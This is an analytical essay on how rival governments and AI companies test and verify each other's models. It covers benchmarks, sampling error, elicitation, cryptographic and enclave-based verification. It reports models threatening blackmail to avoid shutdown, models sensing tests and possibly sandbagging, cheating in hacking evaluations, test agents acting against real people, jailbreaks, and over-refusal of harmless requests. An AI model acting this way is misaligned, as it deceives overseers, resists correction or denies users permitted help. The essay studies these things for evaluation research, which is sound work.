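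CAISI took steps to be fair. It chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to show that it had set the model up properly. It also reported that DeepSeek was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, a result unlikely to please Lutnick. In 2025 it had announced that an American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5 mini, could match DeepSeek's best model for 35% less.

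CAISI's weighting is easier to criticise. It gives five subjects equal weight, but CAISI tested V4 on only one benchmark in hacking and one in abstract reasoning. V4 did badly on both, and together they made up about two-fifths of its overall score, while three mathematics benchmarks on which it did very well shared one-fifth. Another evaluator could reasonably have chosen different weights and found a smaller gap.

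The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suspected CAISI of a political agenda. It contrasted the widening gap in CAISI's chart with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which the gap between the United States and China had held fairly steady. CAISI does not seem to have replied. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) later estimated that DeepSeek's V4 performed like closed American models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Estimates of DeepSeek's lag thus range from its own figure of two months to CAISI's eight.

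### Praise, and results that never came out

In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, against American models including GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, about level with an American model from six months before. None of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried hijacked it. Z.ai had advertised GLM-5.2 as falling between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming. CAISI disagreed, because GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. PortBench is private, as are CAISI's hijacking scenarios and lists of dangerous requests. For the mathematics problems, CAISI used the prompt Z.ai recommended, without which the scores would have been 5–10% lower.

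A week after releasing that report, CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with UK AISI. This time the evaluators tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before the company had released the weights, and the hosting arrangements limited them to a few hacking tests. K3 performed well below the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models, although it completed the whole attack in one of ten tries. On 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

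CAISI's praise for GLM-5.2 is easy to believe, but readers also have to consider the results it has not published. A former US official recalls in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its January 2025 release, and that the results stayed inside the department for months while its leaders failed to decide what to do with them.

Publication has since become more erratic. In an August letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda. The reports on V4 and GLM-5.2 do not include these results. Khanna also asked about press reports that the government had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments, and noted that one director had lasted four days and the next three months. Khanna is a political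 opponent of the administration, but his complaint is still a problem for CAISI, because a government that can withhold results about a rival's models can withhold the favorable ones.

### Silence from the Chinese side

Neither the Chinese government nor DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai seems to have responded publicly to any of these evaluations. Beijing did respond when a US advisory in September 2026 accused those three companies and Alibaba of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. The Associated Press (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and distillation a common practice, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. That dispute is about how the companies built their models, so it doesn't show whether Beijing accepts CAISI's scores.

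Beijing probably answered the accusation and ignored the scores because an accusation of theft can lead to sanctions, while nobody has yet punished a company for a test result such as the 44% score on PortBench. That could change if Washington followed the former official in Just Security, who wants to use test results as evidence for restrictions, including rules that would stop American firms hosting certain Chinese models. Beijing would then have to start contesting the measurements, and Chinese developers would have a reason to make testing harder.

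The closest thing to a Chinese response concerned a different document, a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which called for the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. The Chinese journal 文化纵横 published a translation in September. In its introduction, reproduced in Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), the journal described the report as a product of "confrontational" thinking whose supposed threats served to lobby for suppressing China, but did not dispute any scores. The headline on Huxiu, a Chinese business site, presented the report as a rare admission by American hawks that they were losing ground. Chinese readers could thus discount the warning as propaganda and accept the concession that China had made progress, as Kydd's theory predicts people do with a hostile source.

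Chinese state media prefer a different measure, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the two countries' best models at around 3%, the lowest on record. This need not contradict a gap of several months. V4 was within three points of GPT-5.5 on every mathematics benchmark CAISI gave it, because both models scored near the maximum, but it was 34 points behind on PortBench.

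Z.ai may have reacted to a CAISI report without saying so. CAISI noted in July that Z.ai had published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2. For the next version, Z.ai published its result on ExploitBench, a benchmark CAISI had used, and held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing with outside partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. There is no evidence that CAISI's report was the reason. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, and that might have made any developer more careful about releasing a model that could hack.

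American readers haven't been much reassured by the results either. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* points out that evaluations have consistently found Chinese models behind over the past year, while people in Washington kept talking as if China were about to win. Qian thinks the anxiety comes from a fear that benchmarks miss something. In November a joint report from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) made nearly that argument. It warned that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect", and a rival who believes this won't be calmed by another reassuring test result.

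### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese evaluators have a harder job testing American models because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China and keep the weights of their strongest models secret. Still, in July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a risk analysis of Chinese and American models and concluded that none had crossed its "red lines" for dangerous abilities. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, later launched a public platform that compares the risks of models from both countries.

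No American company or agency seems to have publicly accepted or disputed either. They had little to object to, because a finding that every model is below the line embarrasses no one. A Chinese finding that an American model had crossed it would be a much better test of whether the US government takes Chinese evaluations seriously.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own internal safety tests on the other's public models through the developer API. Each company relaxed some of its outer safety filters so that the other could test the underlying model. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, which compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini with Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

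An automated auditor, a version of Claude, did most of the work by playing users and inventing situations to tempt the model under test. In one, the model controlled a city's water during a drought and found that luxury hotels were getting over 200 times as much water per person as the slums. The auditor held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with the models and 250 longer ones. Another Claude model scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model had produced them.

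Anthropic's researchers judged o3 to be at least as well behaved as their own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, giving simulated users detailed help with drug recipes, bombs and planning terrorist attacks, often after a simple direct request. Every model except o3 struggled with sycophancy, agreeing too readily with users and, in the worst cases, with their delusions. But o3 refused harmless requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with under 1% for Sonnet 4.

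In its half of the joint evaluation, OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the right instructions when a user's request conflicted with the developer's, but somewhat easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy, they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and got more wrong.

Both companies warned against exact comparisons because each knew its own models far better than the other's. Anthropic's researchers also couldn't read the private reasoning of OpenAI's models and had to leave out o3-pro, which didn't work with their tools. They called the absolute scores meaningless because the scores depended heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts.

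The evaluation rated o3 level with Claude or ahead of it, which would be unlikely if the test were rigged. That eases the worry that Claude, as both examiner and judge, might favour other Claude models. The result also makes the criticism of GPT-4.1 more believable, because an evaluator that always criticised competitors would have criticised o3 too.

Neither company publicly disputed the other's findings. Bowman and colleagues wrote that they had learned about limitations in Anthropic's models from OpenAI's results. OpenAI replied to the criticism of its models by pointing to GPT-5, released that August, which it said was less sycophantic and harder to misuse. GPT-5 must have been nearly finished when the tests ended, so they probably contributed little to the improvement.

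The companies exchanged results before publishing to avoid major misunderstandings, and each could damage the other's reputation. That risk discourages unfair reports, but also harsh ones. The stakes were low too, because all the models were already on the market and no result could delay a release.

Goodwill between the two companies was also fragile. After the tests but before the reports came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though it said it would continue to allow access for safety evaluations.

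### A contract that nobody signed

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed making the arrangement legally binding. Under the draft, each company would test the other's models for flaws and dangers. According to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the original story, each would get access only to the other's commercially released models, and both promised to keep none of the other's data from the tests.

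The promise about data matters because a company that ran thousands of tests on a competitor's best model and kept the transcripts could use them to train its own model through distillation. A binding contract could also have protected the tests from another dispute over terms of service.

The draft excluded unreleased models, which would have limited what the tests could do, because companies that fear a race worry mostly about what a rival is about to release or is using internally. The tests would still have been useful for finding product faults that customers were already exposed to.

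The talks nearly produced a deal, according to the headline of the original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. It is unclear why the companies didn't sign. The report suggested that OpenAI might return to the idea after the summer's security incidents, but by the autumn both companies were negotiating with outside evaluators instead.

### Which findings did anyone use?

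Among these cases, only the 2025 exercise between the companies led a tested side to say publicly that it had learned something. DeepSeek and Z.ai have claimed better results for their models, which still conflict with CAISI's scores, but they did so in their own release documents, not in reply to CAISI. So Chinese developers have ignored the American findings more than disputed them.

Consent is the better explanation for the difference. OpenAI had agreed to the tests, had seen the results in advance and was testing Anthropic at the same time, so a flat denial would have made its own tests of Anthropic look worse. CAISI tested DeepSeek without asking, and DeepSeek had nothing to lose by saying nothing. The technical quality of the tests can't explain the difference, because Anthropic's were in some ways rougher than CAISI's, with an arbitrary set of prompts and no attempt at precise comparison.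 OpenAI and Anthropic also share a legal system and many professional ties, which would make cooperation easier for them under any arrangement.

### If anyone can repeat the test

Open weights should in principle make the evaluator's honesty matter less. When CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 never refused to help build an exploit, a Chinese university can download the same weights and try for itself. CAISI's own report gave GLM-5.2 21% on ExploitBench, and six days later the joint report on Kimi K3 gave the same model 24%, with no explanation for the difference. Because the benchmark is public, anyone with the weights and enough computing power can look for the reason.

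But repeating an evaluation requires the tasks as well as the model. DeepSeek can't rerun PortBench, on which V4 did much worse than DeepSeek's own tests implied, because CAISI has not released the benchmark. Publishing the tasks would let DeepSeek check the score, but it would also let every developer train on them. A reasonable compromise would be for CAISI to publish each private benchmark after replacing it.

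The American side of the comparison is also closed, because CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. A sceptical laboratory in Shanghai could confirm that GLM-5.2 scores 42% but would have to take CAISI's word that Mythos Preview scores 80%, so it couldn't verify the gap between them.

Repeating a test also provides weaker evidence about a model's safety than about its abilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so CAISI treats its safeguard results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so its results may not apply to the versions that Z.ai and DeepSeek serve to their customers.

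Beijing may soon make the weights of Chinese models harder to get. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding AI technologies to its list of export controls and, in the meantime, required companies to register exports of the listed technologies beforehand, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft is unclear about what counts as exporting a model. If posting weights on a public website counts, foreign evaluators could lose the access that has let them test Chinese models without an invitation.

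## Are tests of frontier AI strong enough to settle a dispute?

Repeating a test helps only if the test is good enough to decide the question. Suppose Alder and Birch have solved their problems over access and agree that the testers are honest. They set the line at 50 break-ins this time, and Alder's model breaks into 56 of the 100 practice computers. Alder can still dispute the verdict without accusing anyone of cheating.

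### 56 out of 100

The practice computers are a sample of those the testers could have built, and a different hundred would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error of a success rate p on n independent tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is about 5 percentage points. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors each way, runs from about 46% to 66%. Alder can argue that its model's true rate might be 48% and Birch that it might be 64%, and the score is consistent with both. A model whose true rate was exactly 50% would score 56 or more about 14% of the time.

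With 1,000 tasks and the same success rate, the interval would run from about 53% to 59%, and Alder could no longer blame the result on luck. About 270 tasks would have been enough to put the whole interval above the line.

But the formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If the testers built 20 kinds of computer and made five near-copies of each, a model that breaks into one copy will probably break into the other four. The testers would then have only about 20 tasks' worth of evidence, and the interval would run from 34% to 78%.

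The companies also have to agree on what counts as a success. In hacking tests that government institutes ran jointly in 2025, one AI agent had mixed results on 45 of 79 tasks, solving each in some of its ten attempts but not in others, according to Seah, Zheng and colleagues' *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026). Birch would want one success in ten to count, since a real attacker can keep trying, while Alder would prefer to use the average success rate.

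If they agreed to let the count decide, like the pass mark in an exam, that would settle who passed but not what Alder's model can do, which is what Birch wants to know.

### Three laboratories, one model

Adding tasks reduces sampling error but not differences in how laboratories run the test. A network of government AI institutes has measured how large those differences can be. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

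In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the same public benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives their scores.

| | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first results | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
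| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The British and American teams reported margins of error of about half a point, so luck can't explain a 6.5-point gap in mathematics. The three teams met weekly, shared their code and logs, and read the transcripts together. They traced the mathematics gap to how long the software let an answer run and how it picked the final number out of the text. The reading gap arose because the Americans had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones.

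These teams were allies, and nothing depended on the answer. If an American and a Chinese laboratory reported 96.4 and 89.9 for the same model, each could easily suspect the other of bad faith. To find the harmless explanation, they would have to exchange code and transcripts while still suspecting each other.

Later exercises used harder tests. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes the second, in which every member except the United States tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Korea AISI reports that the models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and that the problems included imperfect translation and subjective grading.

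The same nine members ran the third exercise, published in July 2025, on AI agents. One half covered fraud and leaks of private data. Two AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and people checked the grades. The AI judges disagreed with the people about 23% and 28% of the time and were too lenient in most languages, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

In the other half, the UK, Australia and the EU tested two openly available models on hacking tasks. Each institute varied different settings, so the results don't give a gap between laboratories like the one in 2024. But Seah and colleagues found signs of a broken test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. In one task, the agent was told to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of that mistake. The percentages come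 from a keyword search, which can mislabel a failure, and a better model might have worked around the faults. Still, a developer with a low score would ask how many of its failures the test had caused.

Reading the transcripts of a test can show why a model failed, but it is slow. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long, and attributes some failures to refusals and faulty tools.

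In July 2026 the network, now called NAAIMES, published its first common guidance for outside evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026). It could help rivals who want to agree on methods in advance, but it excludes tests of agents, safeguards and models' tendencies, which they are most likely to argue about. It also does not cover how to interpret a result. Members plan to address agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

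### How hard did the testers try?

The American team's extra work on its instructions is called elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability in a test. A low score can mean a weak model or weak elicitation, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

Elicitation includes the computing budget, which evaluators usually count in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In the 2025 exercise, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes. The participants warned that extra tokens might help more capable models, and they did. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they reach the same success rate on 14-hour tasks.

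If a model's score is still rising when its computing budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound on its ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models with budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger than benchmarks usually allow. The extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, as in hacking and programming, which are also the abilities rivals worry about. On a set of health questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget.

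Treating two models identically can be unfair to one of them. In the 2025 exercise, the institutes varied temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Going from the lowest value to the highest cut one model's average score on a set of hacking tasks by 39%, while the other model's score changed much less. NAAIMES recommends scoring every model the same way but allows evaluators to adapt their instructions to each one when they want to know the most it can do. This is sensible, but Birch could then complain that the testers worked harder on Alder's model, or that they didn't work hard enough on it. The guidance asks evaluators to record every change and its effect, which at least lets the companies argue about specific changes.

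### Questions that wear out

Tests of frontier systems also stop working as models improve. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. When scores approach the maximum, a test tends to make the weaker model look closer to the leader than it is, as the mathematics benchmarks did with DeepSeek's V4.

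GPT-6 Astra scored only 39% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, noze's commentary on the release. The flaws in the original version may have been in the model's training data, or the newer ones may be harder. Comparing the two scores doesn't show which explanation is right.

Evaluators could limit leaks by publishing private questions only after replacing them, as CAISI could with PortBench, but someone would have to keep writing new ones.

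### Models that can tell a test from real use

Every test assumes that a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three leading American companies did better than its predecessors.

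A model may recognise a test when asked without changing its behaviour because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1% between monitored and unmonitored settings. It also cites a 2026 finding that models' written remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But in other experiments that Li and colleagues review, altering the internal signals that track whether a situation is a test also changed the models' safety-related behaviour.

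Test results could be wrong in either direction. A model might behave better because it is being observed, or worse because it has worked out that the simulation isn't real. It might also deliberately score below its ability, and a suspicious rival would wonder whether the developer had trained it to do so.

It is difficult for an evaluator to hide the signs of a test. UK AISI reported that in April 2026 it put an agent into a sealed test environment with countermeasures, and the agent still identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was being tested. That was the right decision, like the CTBTO's admission that the tremors of June 2020 were too small to explain,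 but it gave no reassurance to anyone who wanted it.

### A strong finding with a mistake in it

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The institute had spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike in earlier simulations, the institute had not planted a way in. Each model started with a connection to the network and no passwords, and had to seize the administrator's account in the research division.

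Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Sampling error hardly matters here, even with only 12 runs, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time.

A misconfigured router let a model disguise its traffic as coming from inside the network, so it could reach protected systems without first breaking through the outer ones, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute disclosed the error itself and will correct it in the next version of the range, which will test one starting position outside the network and one inside.

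A hostile reader can therefore reject the claim that these models break into a hardened company from outside. The narrower claim still holds that the models can take over such a network without passwords or human help once an intruder is inside. The task was still hard despite the error, since GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it. By publishing a flaw in its own headline result, the institute also made the rest of the report easier to believe. If OpenAI or a foreign government had found the router first, it could have used the mistake to discredit the whole report.

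The institute also listed the other ways the simulation was easier than reality. It had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections for passwords, and no security staff were watching the network. The models also worked without internet access, which is less realistic but prudent, because the institute's test agents had acted against real people and organisations earlier in the year. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

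### "It did" and "it can't"

The Zero Energy finding is strong because it is about something the models did, and one success is enough to establish an ability. The main danger is that a recorded success may not be a real break-in. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A rival who can read the transcripts can usually tell whether a success was genuine.

Findings about what a model tends to do are weaker, even when the model did it in a test. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that models threatened to blackmail a fictional employee who planned to shut them down. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the researchers had kept closing off the models' other options until blackmail looked like the best one left. They defended this as a way to find out what models might do under pressure. That is reasonable, but the result is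 little evidence of how often a model would do so in ordinary use. That July, UK AISI researchers complained that many such tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions.

It is much harder to show that a model can't do something than that it can, because the claim covers every instruction, tool and budget that anyone might try. Even a model that fails ten times out of ten could have a true success rate as high as 26%. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview failed to finish an attack on a simulated industrial plant, UK AISI noted that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at such attacks, since it had got stuck on the ordinary office computers. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the model then finished the attack in three of ten tries.

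The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". By December the same model had taken over Zero Energy. The targets were different, so Irregular wasn't wrong, but anyone who had taken its finding to mean that the model couldn't beat good defences would have been falsely reassured for about ten weeks.

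A rival who fears falling behind mostly needs a finding that the other side's model can't do something dangerous. Weak elicitation makes that finding less reassuring. If the honest schoolteacher at the lake caught only half of violations instead of 80%, her clean report would lower a 20% suspicion to about 12% instead of 5%.

Evaluators can strengthen negative findings by narrowing them. A rival can attack or accept a claim such as "The model broke into 12 of 100 computers, with these tools and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and its score stopped rising after 20 million." UK AISI is trying to define the smallest budget at which such a result becomes informative, by checking whether more computing power still lets a model complete harder tasks. Testers could also include computers that a weaker model is known to be able to break into, much as the OPCW sends its laboratories samples with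 known contents. If Alder's model failed on those, Birch would have reason to suspect the set-up or the model.

A narrow finding also goes out of date quickly. The specimen mandate lets a finding stand for six months if nobody retrains the model, which may be too long. As tokens get cheaper and the software around models improves, an attacker can get more out of the same model than the testers did.

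## How could a rival check a finding without seeing the model?

Suppose the testers report that Alder's model broke into 31 of the 100 practice computers, under the agreed limit of 40. Birch wants to check this, but Alder won't hand over the model, because anyone with a copy could run it or build on it. So Birch has to rule out five kinds of cheating without seeing the model:

- Alder submitted a weaker model than the one it declared.
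- Someone changed the test, for instance by swapping in harder computers.
- The run was not honest, because Alder faked some of the model's failures.
- Someone altered the score afterwards.
- Alder has a stronger model that it never declared.

Cryptography and special hardware can do a lot to prevent cheating in the test itself, but they help much less if Alder has a model it never mentioned.

### Fixing the model and the questions in advance

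A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one digit of the file produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can work back from the hash to the file or make a second file with the same hash. Alder can therefore publish the hash of its model without revealing anything else about it. The hash should cover the model's weights and also the instructions and software around the model, because those affect the score too.

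The testers can publish a hash of the practice computers and the scoring rules before the test. When they retire the test, they release the files, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm nobody swapped the tasks. They can also publish a hash of Alder's score as soon as the run ends, so nobody can change it unnoticed while Birch's model is being tested. There are only 101 possible scores, so Birch could hash each one and see which matched. To prevent this, the testers add a long random number to the score before hashing it, and reveal the number later.

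Hashes show whether someone changed the test or the score after publication. They also identify which model Alder declared, but Birch still can't tell whether that was the model tested.

### A computer that its owner can't read

A secure enclave is a walled-off part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how two parties can use an enclave to run an evaluation while hiding the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer. The method relies on secret numbers that the chip's maker burns into each chip at the factory. These numbers give the chip a signature, and the maker publishes certificates that let anyone recognise that signature.

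1. One party rents a computer with an enclave from a cloud company and starts it. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads.
2. The developer and the evaluator each send the enclave a random number. The chip returns the hashes and the number under its signature. This is the attestation, and the number proves that it is not a copy of an old one.
3. Each party compares the hashes with those of the software it expects, which it can compute from published source code.
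4. The developer sends in its model and the evaluator sends in its test, both encrypted. The enclave runs their code only when both have approved it. Either may black out secret lines if the software can confirm that those lines only call functions that can't send data out.
5. The enclave releases the agreed result.

If the attestation includes the hash that Alder published, it can show that the declared model took the agreed test and that nobody interfered with the run. The enclave can also sign the score. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes posting results to a public registry so that users can check that they are using the model that passed. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* thought current methods could prove which version of a model is running.

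Google tried the method in 2026. In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that two outside evaluators had tested one of Google's Gemini models in an enclave. The evaluators were the Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, the research institute where Brundage works. AVERI used prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's answers.

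Earlier attempts had much less at stake. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a 2024 trial with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic that tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public dataset. OpenMined is the nonprofit that makes PySyft, the software used in both trials. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets.

The Gemini pilot would not have satisfied a rival. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip's maker don't collude against them. Google was both the cloud company and the developer of the model being tested, and its own services signed and verified the attestation. Gemini also used some proprietary code that AVERI could not inspect. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits, which was reasonable in a pilot meant mainly to keep test questions out of training data. Birch could not accept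 them, because it would be checking whether Alder had lied.

The model was also small enough to run on a single NVIDIA H100 chip, while the largest models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues name testing a model across many chips as the next step. A hacking test would add another difficulty, because the practice computers would also have to run inside the sealed environment, or the model would need a connection to the outside. Trask and colleagues report that enclaves slow the computation by less than 5%, and that most of the effort went into legal agreements and reading code.

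### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets Alder convince Birch that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. Here the statement would be that the model with the published hash produced this output from this input. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the auditor learns that the hidden weights satisfy the stated relation, but nothing more about them. To fake the proof, Alder would have to break the mathematics behind it, and bribing a chip maker wouldn't help.

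The difficulty is producing the proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an existing system, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a tiny model by current standards. Checking the proof took about two seconds. At 388 seconds each, proving a million runs one after another would take about 12 years.

The same paper offers a faster method. The developer commits to a record of the whole computation, which takes about six milliseconds, then reveals one path through the network, which takes 12 milliseconds to check. But the proof must include the weights along that path, so the rival sees a small piece of the model. A single check might also miss cheating elsewhere in the network.

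*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system that can handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, while keeping proof size and checking time constant. Birch could check the proof easily, but Alder would still have to produce it.

These proofs can establish that the declared model gave particular answers to the agreed questions. In a hacking test, they would show which commands the model typed, but Birch would need other evidence of how the practice computers responded. A proof about one model also does not cover other models.

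### Running the test again

Birch could also send its own staff to watch the test or repeat it, much as Chinese specialists take their own share of the samples at Fukushima. Watching would be of limited use, because an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

Repeating the test is more useful, and Birch need not repeat all of it. Suppose Alder's model broke into 45 computers in 100 attempts, and Alder faked six failures to lower the score to 39. Before anyone checks, Alder must publish hashes of the full records of all 100 attempts. Birch then chooses attempts at random, and both sides rerun them. If Birch picks 20, it has a 25% chance of missing all six fakes, which falls to about 4% if it picks 40.

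The calculation assumes that an honest rerun matches the original. Small differences in how chips round and order their sums can change one word of the output, after which the two runs diverge. The parties would have to control these differences in advance, or every mismatch would look like fraud.

They would also need a computer that both trust. Birch could fake a rerun on its own computers or steal the model once it was there, and Alder could fake a rerun on its own. Several researchers have proposed using a data centre that both sides have inspected, which would solve this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

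*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a researcher's working draft, proposes a way to avoid relying on any single chip. Devices on the cables of Alder's data centre copy and hash the traffic between its computers. Birch receives only the hashes, and Alder keeps the traffic. Later, Birch picks some hashes at random, and Alder must feed the matching records into a sealed room with no outside connection. Several machines from different suppliers redo the work there and compare answers, and only a result in an agreed format leaves the room. Each side can rely on the critical devices it built. Guards and cameras watch the building because neither side can be sure that hardware seals would stop a government.

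The draft relies on cheaters wanting to stay hidden. Someone who has to get past random checks every day for a year will probably fail at least once, so the checks can be sparse. But if a hash doesn't match, the cause could be cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. A cheater could blame a malfunction, and a suspicious verifier could treat every malfunction as cheating. The draft therefore proposes that the parties first measure the system's ordinary error rate and agree on steps for investigating a mismatch. Ceasefire monitors have the same difficulty telling accidents from attacks, but here engineers can practise beforehand.

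*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method that records everything that goes into and out of a cluster of AI chips, which gives the parties raw evidence of what the chips did. Someone must still judge whether the chips' activity complied with the rules.

### The model nobody declared

Suppose every technique above works perfectly. Birch thinks there is a 20% chance that Alder has a model over the limit and that, if it does, there is a 50% chance that Alder hasn't declared it. Proof that the declared model passed lowers Birch's suspicion that Alder has a model over the limit only to 11%. A clean report from the schoolteacher lowered suspicion about as far when the southern village thought there was a 30% chance that the north had bought her. If Birch could also detect half of all undeclared models and found none, the same proof would lower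 its suspicion to 6%. So even a crude search for hidden models would add a lot to a perfect test.

One way to check is to account for how Alder used its computing power. A data centre with 10,000 AI chips can supply 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If Alder can show how it used 95% of them, the remaining 1.08 million could run 1,000 chips for 45 days. That is too few to train a leading model from scratch, but it might be enough to make an existing one better at hacking. Accounting that starts next month would not reveal a model that Alder trained last year.

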